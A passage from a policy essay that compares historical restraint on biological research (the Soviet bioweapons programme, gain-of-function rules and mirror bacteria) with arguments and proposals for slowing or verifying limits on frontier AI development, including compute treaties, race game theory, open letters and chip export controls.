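Money is a bigger obstacle, and Russell's list does not include it. If a company charged $100,000 for each of the dozen annual American births that might benefit from embryo editing, it would earn only $1.2 million a year. Governments and companies have put many billions of dollars into AI. Russell quotes Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" to regulate it. This is too strong as a general rule, since companies do much of the world's drug development and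 still need approval to sell their drugs. But drug companies grew used to regulators over decades, and a limit on the most capable models would threaten what AI companies most want to sell.

AI also has far more military value than germline editing. Russell quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and calls it essentially correct. A government that expects AI to help its armed forces has strong reason to doubt that its rivals will hold back and to continue its own research. An edited child would take about twenty years to become useful to an army, so governments lost almost no military advantage by forbidding germline editing.

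## Bioweapons, dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

Governments have also tried to restrain biological work that armies wanted or many scientists considered essential. These attempts went less smoothly than the restraint on germline editing, and one failed on an enormous scale.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing on 10 April 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and provided for inspections, as the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

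The Soviet Union signed the treaty just as it was greatly expanding its weapons programme, which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes as by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, it had some forty sites, and about half its staff developed weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* says that between 25,000 and 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its height.

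Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and no inspector had the right to check. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, ordered an end to research on offensive biological weapons. The Wikipedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes a 2012 history that says officials did not obey him.

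The Soviet bioweapons programme is the best evidence for doubting that research can be controlled. The Soviet government promised to give up biological weapons, then employed tens of thousands of people to work on them for about 17 years before a defector exposed the scale of the programme. It wanted to continue because the weapons had military value. It could hide the work because vaccine and weapons laboratories need much the same buildings, equipment and skills. Even an inspector would have found many people doing the civilian work that Biopreparat claimed to do.

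But the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. British and American inspectors secretly visited some of the sites, Times Higher Education reports, but only after Pasechnik defected, so nobody verified the ban for most of the programme's life. Negotiators later tried to add an organisation whose staff would visit laboratories. According to the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, by early 2001 they still disagreed about export controls and how much the visitors could see. The United States rejected the draft that summer. Iraq also violated the treaty, which still has no formal verification system. *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that members have used the treaty's complaint procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia complained about Ukrainian laboratories on the basis of a debunked conspiracy theory.

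The lack of inspections also made it harder for honest members to prove that they were honest. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's first deputy chief, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating as well. He was wrong, since President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in November 1969 and the United States had destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972. A great power thus gave up military research before any treaty required it, though it risked little because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

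### Which experiments count as dangerous?

Some virologists alter viruses to learn how they might evolve, and the altered viruses may spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters of this work, known as gain-of-function research, say it helps scientists prepare vaccines and recognise threats early. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

Flu researchers themselves called the first halt in 2012. They agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days after two teams found that a more transmissible bird flu was possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), and later extended the halt to about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, though officials exempted some projects.

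This funding pause lasted three years, about five times as long as the moratorium that ended at Asilomar, even though many virologists plainly wanted to carry on. This is good evidence that a government can slow research, at least when it funds the work. Scientists with private or foreign money were free to continue.

The system that replaced the pause depended on the definition of a "potential pandemic pathogen", roughly a pathogen likely both to spread widely among people and to make them very ill. A committee at the US health department had to review any proposal expected to produce an enhanced one. The NIH decided which proposals to send, and the committee saw only a handful in its first few years.

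The Covid-19 pandemic exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The NIH had helped fund experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its officials said the experiments did not need the committee's review because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people. Critics accused the NIH of funding "gain-of-function" research, using the term in its ordinary, wider sense. Both sides could be right under their own definitions, but that did not settle whether the experiments were safe.

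Officials wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it he blamed the previous administration for lax oversight and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. On 18 June the NIH told institutions to check all their projects by 30 June (Elliott, 2025). Agencies paused 40 projects that year. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

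*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If it is unclear whether a project fits this definition, an independent panel must review it first. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

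Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy instead classifies research by what it could lead to. A list is easy to apply but leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. A definition based on consequences covers those dangers, but somebody has to predict the consequences. Under the policy, a project has the potential for a bad outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but no number is given. One careful reviewer might take that to mean a 1% chance, while another might take it to mean 20%.

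Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. There is already evidence that it is too strict. About half of the 40 paused projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they stayed paused after the new policy came out. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make the country less able to handle outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

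The policy may also be too loose. It cannot stop privately funded research, because that would take an act of Congress. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. Those that do receive it rely on researchers to judge their own proposals, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. A laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a false declaration. Because the wording is so vague, careless scientists may sincerely declare dangerous work safe, and cautious ones may abandon harmless work to avoid the penalty.

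The rules are also taking a long time to reach laboratories. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the new system is working. Scientists have faced three sets of American rules in under ten years, partly because governments changed. But replacing the rules so often would have been much harder if experts had agreed on what to forbid.

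### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA, for example, and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

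Not long ago, making mirror bacteria was a respectable ambition. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. The foundation then awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool.

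The change of mind began with Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist outside that group, who grew worried about what such bacteria might do if they escaped. In 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. He and others then assembled a larger group to try to refute the idea that mirror life would threaten human existence. This larger group included Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants. She ended up convinced of the danger and embarrassed that she had not seen it herself.

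Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* in December 2024, with a separate 299-page technical report. They argued that immune systems and natural predators might fail to control mirror bacteria, which could then infect many species and spread around the world. They wrote that they could not rule this out, that no containment would be reliable enough, and that nobody could reverse the damage. Most of the 38 signatories had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria.

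They proposed that nobody create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse to support work with that goal and governments to consider controls on a few of the technologies that would make it possible. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Like Berg's group before Asilomar, they kept the restrictions narrow, which has probably made it easier for others to agree.

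### From warning to policy

Scientists and officials discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the scientists had set up. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks.

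Some institutions responded more strongly than others. According to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately imposed a moratorium, because he thought a ban on directly trying to create mirror life should be uncontroversial.

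The American policy of July 2026 went further than most of these measures by banning, in a footnote, federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu noted that no government had yet passed a law against the research. As far as anyone knows, nobody is trying to build a mirror organism (Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

### The dissenters

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, who argued in *Nature* that limits on basic research would be premature (Zhu, 2025). His laboratory needed nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Some molecules on the surface of cells already occur in both mirror-image forms, so immune systems might cope with mirror bacteria better than the warning suggests. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist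 at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror bacteria were "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity.

Zhu also argues that if a danger this remote justifies a moratorium, similar precautions would be warranted across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. He thinks it would have been a mistake to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity.

The warning from Adamala and colleagues relies on roughly this rule: nobody should create something that might do irreversible harm everywhere when it offers few benefits that people can't get in other ways. The rule doesn't cover alternating current, because an electrical accident harms the people nearby, engineers can learn from it, and the benefits of alternating current were enormous. The reply would succeed if the warning relied on a broader rule against anything that might one day be dangerous.

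Zhu suggests waiting to write rules until somebody assembles an ordinary cell from parts. He expects that there will still be time then, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think waiting is unsafe because they see few reliable early warning signs and believe containment may become impossible once the first experiment succeeds.

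Zhu may be right about the science, but his plan also requires governments to act quickly after the checkpoint. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, since its members spent years negotiating over inspectors and never got them. Governments could agree now to ban the final step, which Zhu's own work does not need, and they would lose little by doing so.

The harder dispute is about which steps toward mirror bacteria should be allowed, and a pledge never to create the bacteria would not settle it. Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins in cells, because she thinks getting from there to mirror bacteria would be fairly easy. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and expects it to speed up the discovery of medicines.

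### Restraint before the thing exists

Mirror bacteria are the closest parallel in biology to superintelligence. Berg could postpone an experiment he was ready to do, and He Jiankui's critics could point to three gene-edited children. But nobody has made mirror bacteria or superintelligence, so the people who warn about them have to argue from theory. They also cannot settle the question by experiment, because if they are right, the experiment would cause the disaster they warn about.

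The restraint on germline editing survived one violation, but a ban on mirror bacteria or superhuman AI might not, because bacteria multiply and software can be copied.

The case is also a counterexample to a common form of the uncontrollability argument, that scientists never give up an exciting project until something has gone wrong. Adamala and others gave one up after reading and arguing, though they still had the skills and could have sought more funding. But nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 2024, just as hardly anyone could have edited a chosen gene in an embryo before CRISPR. The main test of this restraint will come when a competent laboratory could build a mirror bacterium in a year.

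The biggest difference between banning mirror bacteria and banning superintelligence is what people would give up. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so a ban on the bacteria leaves most of the benefits. The expected benefits of superintelligence are much larger, and there is no obvious way to get all of them from weaker systems. The narrow rule that supports a ban on mirror bacteria therefore doesn't automatically apply to superintelligence. Someone who wants to ban both has to argue that the harm from superintelligence would outweigh even very large benefits, or that safer AI could supply enough of them.

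A ban on mirror bacteria is also easier to define than a ban on superhuman AI, because an organism either consists of mirror-image molecules or does not. AI models become more capable gradually, and companies can sell each one along the way.

### What made control easier or harder

The three cases differ in ways that help to explain how well restraint has worked.

| | Biological weapons | Making viruses more dangerous | Mirror bacteria |
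|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect the work? | Hardly, without inspections | Usually, if researchers seek grants and publish | Partly, but with few reliable warning signs |
| Military value | High in Soviet eyes, low in American ones | Possible, but not the usual purpose | Doubtful, since the bacteria could harm their makers |
| Commercial value | Almost none | Small and indirect, through vaccines | Small for the bacteria, larger for mirror molecules |
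| Agreement among experts | Wide agreement that nobody should have the weapons | Deep disagreement about benefits and definitions | Wide agreement against creating them, dispute about earlier steps |

Agreement among experts did not stop the Soviet programme. The treaty expressed a nearly universal view, but the Soviet government wanted the weapons and hid them. Agreement matters more when researchers work in the open and depend on public money. Gain-of-function research is fairly easy to find, and the American government has shown that it can stop such work, but the rules keep changing because experts disagree about which experiments are worth the risk.

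A government could still develop mirror bacteria as a weapon, as governments have done with other biological agents, if it came to see them as useful. Kalra and colleagues warn that somebody might assume, wrongly in their view, that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. They want the United States to engage China early, be open about its research, and promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. This advice is sensible because a country has little reason to race for a weapon that might kill its own population. It would be harder to follow if the country expected to control the weapon, as many governments expect to control AI.

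None of the three cases involved strong commercial pressure. Few companies stood to profit from biological weapons or more dangerous viruses, and drug companies can pursue mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Glass worries that this could change. He told Noema that he can imagine a drug company one day promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust it.

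## The argument that AI development cannot be stopped

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published a forceful modern version of the uncontrollability argument, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, including AI agents that replace human workers entirely. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

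Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay with two others, had complained a year earlier that people mistake analogies for arguments. The stream is only an analogy, but the essay also contains arguments.

### Inventions that arrive when they can

Barnett and his co-founders begin with evidence that inventions appear soon after their precursors. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and his co-founders find the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

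These examples are good evidence that the world rarely depends on one inventor. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray, so their case is not evidence about the effect of a rule that binds every inventor. The GPT-4 example even supports the view that AI development can be controlled, because if the supply of computing power determined when the model could appear, anyone who controls that supply can affect when later models appear.

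The essay also notes that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Mechanize, answers that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built long paved roads. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that handcarts don't need animals. The example shows that a society can leave a useful invention unused for centuries, but it is a poor precedent for controlling AI because there is no sign that anybody decided against using the wheel.

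### Technologies too valuable to forgo

In the more serious part of the essay, Barnett and his co-founders say that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite international efforts to limit them. They argue that AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a nation that refused it would quickly fall far behind its rivals.

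A related worry is that software is easy to hide and copy. The essay makes this point only briefly, using encryption as its example. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The comparison fits finished AI models, which people can also copy, much better than training, which needs a huge data center.

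Barnett and his co-founders accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible. Restraint over cloning is therefore weak evidence that countries would hold back from a technology with immediate benefits. They could make the same good reply about germline editing.

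But the essay then concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even for technologies with overwhelming advantages. So it defends only the most cautious version of the claim that AI can't be controlled, which is that nobody can stop it for good. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that people may as well hurry. Delay can still be worthwhile, just as patients want treatments that give them another ten years even though they will die eventually.

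Katja Grace, who also wrote the case study of Asilomar, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The list also includes vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

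Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illness was killing some 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. She suspects that people who think about AI treat any force, however weak, as if it were unlimited, and count a temporary delay as no delay.

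Her list refutes the broad claim that people always develop whatever is valuable. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about technologies that give one country a quick, overwhelming lead over another, because few of her examples would do that. Drago calls even the narrow claim unfalsifiable, since Mechanize can always say that any technology people gave up was not decisive. This is a little unfair, because we can ask in advance whether a technology promises quick military or economic gains, and AI clearly does.

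The essay's own test case, nuclear weapons, gives a mixed result. Governments failed to prevent the weapons, but only nine countries have them, although many others have the money and skill to build them. Grace considers this impressive coordination. Jan Kulveit, replying to Mechanize on the forum LessWrong, adds that humanity's ability to act together can change. He concedes that it is poor today but thinks it is growing, and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose among technologies. That may be true in the long run, but it is little help if AI advances faster than diplomacy.

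### Who makes AI inevitable?

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by O'Sullivan published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, argues that calling superintelligence inevitable helps to make it so. Investors put money into AI because they hear that superintelligence is near, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation because they fear handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI then lack funds. O'Sullivan writes that when technology executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us".

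Drago makes a similar complaint about Mechanize, whose essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. If full automation were certain to arrive on schedule, the company would have little need to recruit people to speed it up.

An interested party can still be right, so neither complaint refutes the essay. O'Sullivan does show that AI progress depends on decisions about money made by a fairly small number of people. But one of his examples counts against him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan rightly presents this as a story about power, but in it people with formal authority over an AI company tried to use that authority and lost. He would give such decisions to the public instead, and he suggests, among other things, international agreements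 that limit the most dangerous research.

### The race as a game

A game between two states, A and B, makes the argument about rivals more precise. Each state chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

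*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster that would harm both states, because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and losing control of AI as a more distant one.

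Now suppose that if either state races, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20. Each state then has an expected loss of 2, no matter which one races.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, because A will suffer the shared loss anyway. Each state does better by doing what the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In *Human Compatible*, Russell similarly says that racing to human-level AI before anyone has solved the problem of controlling it is a negative-sum game.

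We can calculate how much trust A needs to justify pausing. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, from pausing and 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, from racing. Pausing is better when *p* is above one half. For a shared loss of *L*, the threshold is 1/*L*, so with an expected loss of 10, A should pause even if it thinks there is only an 11 percent chance that B will. If *L* is below 1, no amount of trust is enough, and the states again face a prisoner's dilemma.

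Grace's version of the game explicitly includes the chance of disaster. Building AI costs 1, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, and everyone loses 10 in a disaster. With these numbers, players should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. Between those thresholds, each should do what the other does. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss from disaster would lower the 45 percent threshold, so a player whose rival holds back would have less reason to build. The 90 percent threshold would not change, because a player whose rival builds faces the same risk of disaster whether or not they also build.

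These games also show why the argument about rivals is hard to settle. Leaders act on the loss they expect, so a government that thinks a disaster very unlikely will believe it is playing the game in the first table. O'Sullivan regards talk of extinction as a distraction that serves AI companies. Leaders who agreed with him would have less reason to race for superintelligence, but also less reason to think racing would hurt them.

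The two states in the tables are equals, but real states seldom are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leader and a laggard to find the costs at which pausing would be in each one's interest. A leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Inspections could make pausing the better choice even in the first game, in which nobody fears a disaster. In that game, a state gains exactly 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch a racer with probability *d* and the penalty is *F*, the expected penalty is *dF*, so pausing is better when *dF* is greater than 1. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2. With a 10 percent chance, it has to exceed 10, which is more than anything else at stake in the game. It might also be impossible to punish a state that already had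 an obedient superintelligence, so inspectors would need to catch it before then.

### Rules for chips and training

People have proposed several ways to curtail AI research since 2019, when Russell thought that nobody had found a plausible one.

The mildest form of control is licensing, under which a developer would need a government's permission to train or release a powerful model, much as drug companies need approval to sell a drug. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too weak, because regulators, like developers, don't know how to make superintelligence safe. That objection is fair if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but licensing could still slow developers down and make them run tests.

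Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty instead. It limits training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are strict enough to forbid training another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could still use existing models.

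To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. This is fairly practical because AI chips are expensive, only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

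Under that limit, if each chip performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in about two weeks. The rule would therefore make large secret runs very slow, but it would not stop small ones.

The United States and China would lead the treaty and bring in other countries with benefits or sanctions. If a country persisted, members could escalate to disrupting its AI projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase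 openness and trust.

### Ways round the rules

Developers could evade a limit on large data centers by spreading training over many small ones. A thousand permitted clusters of 16 chips, if they worked together perfectly, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. In practice, they would lose a lot of time exchanging data over the internet. The owners would also need 16,000 chips, worth about $500 million, and could hardly buy that many unnoticed from a few closely watched factories. But better methods would reduce the lost time, so the treaty might also prohibit research on decentralized training.

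Downloadable models are harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and a limit on training would not stop people from using a dangerous model they already have. Governments could require chips to run only approved models, but the closest precedent, software meant to stop people copying music and films, has a poor record. This is why Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Copies of a weaker model are a smaller problem, since copying does not make a model more capable.

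The most damaging objection is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less and less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would.

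Limits on compute alone would therefore only delay further advances in AI. To make a halt last, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that improves frontier AI, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

### Catching secret research

A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier also need bigger clusters, which are easier to find.

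Scher lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research or make it less likely, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at exposing secret projects. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, inspectors could work on site full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could screen a company's code for banned methods and pass only suspicious findings to a person, which would protect trade secrets.

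Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run at monitored data centers, where the work is easiest to see. A group that had secretly found a better algorithm would then need a large hidden data center to benefit from it.

Biological weapons show what a determined government can hide when nobody has the right to inspect. Even a legal right to inspect may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these methods to spy on people or suppress legitimate research.

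Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so there are few to watch, and most would probably obey a law against the research. Scher guesses that criminalizing it would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative. Even a tenth of the effort would worry a state that thought one success could be fatal, though the reduction would be a very large gain for a state that mainly wanted more time for safety research.

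Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI companies automate their own research. A hidden project now needs chips and rare experts, who may talk, resign or defect, but it will need only the chips once AI systems can do the research themselves.

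## Attempts to restrain AI development since 2023

No government has signed a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, but campaigners, legislators and AI companies have tried milder measures since 2023. Most of these measures rely on companies to disclose what they are doing or to promise to behave well. The American limits on selling chips to China are the main exception.

### Letters and petitions

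In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly.

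No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google spent part of those six months training Gemini, which it presented in December as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk started his own AI company that year. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was criticising the letter when he said it, so this hardly counts as restraint.

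Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research. But governments could have used the time to train the inspectors and write the laws that they still lacked when he changed his mind about slowing down.

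In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Russell signed this too, but said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. His description understates the proposal, which would make building superintelligence illegal until the conditions were met, and nobody knows when that would be. No government has adopted the prohibition.

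In the third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. People who argue that AI research cannot be controlled make some of the same claims, but the employees treated the problem as one that governments could solve.

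### Chips for China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It has since tightened the rules and sometimes loosened them. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that this site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the overall American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. Chinese companies might have been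 behind even without export controls, but the controls probably explain much of the gap because they also keep these companies from buying the best chipmaking machines.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's supply of chips would suggest. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, a developer with a ninth of the compute should be about two years behind. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. This is partly because a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on a single large training run, and partly because it can learn from American work, including by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would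 have less to distil or steal.

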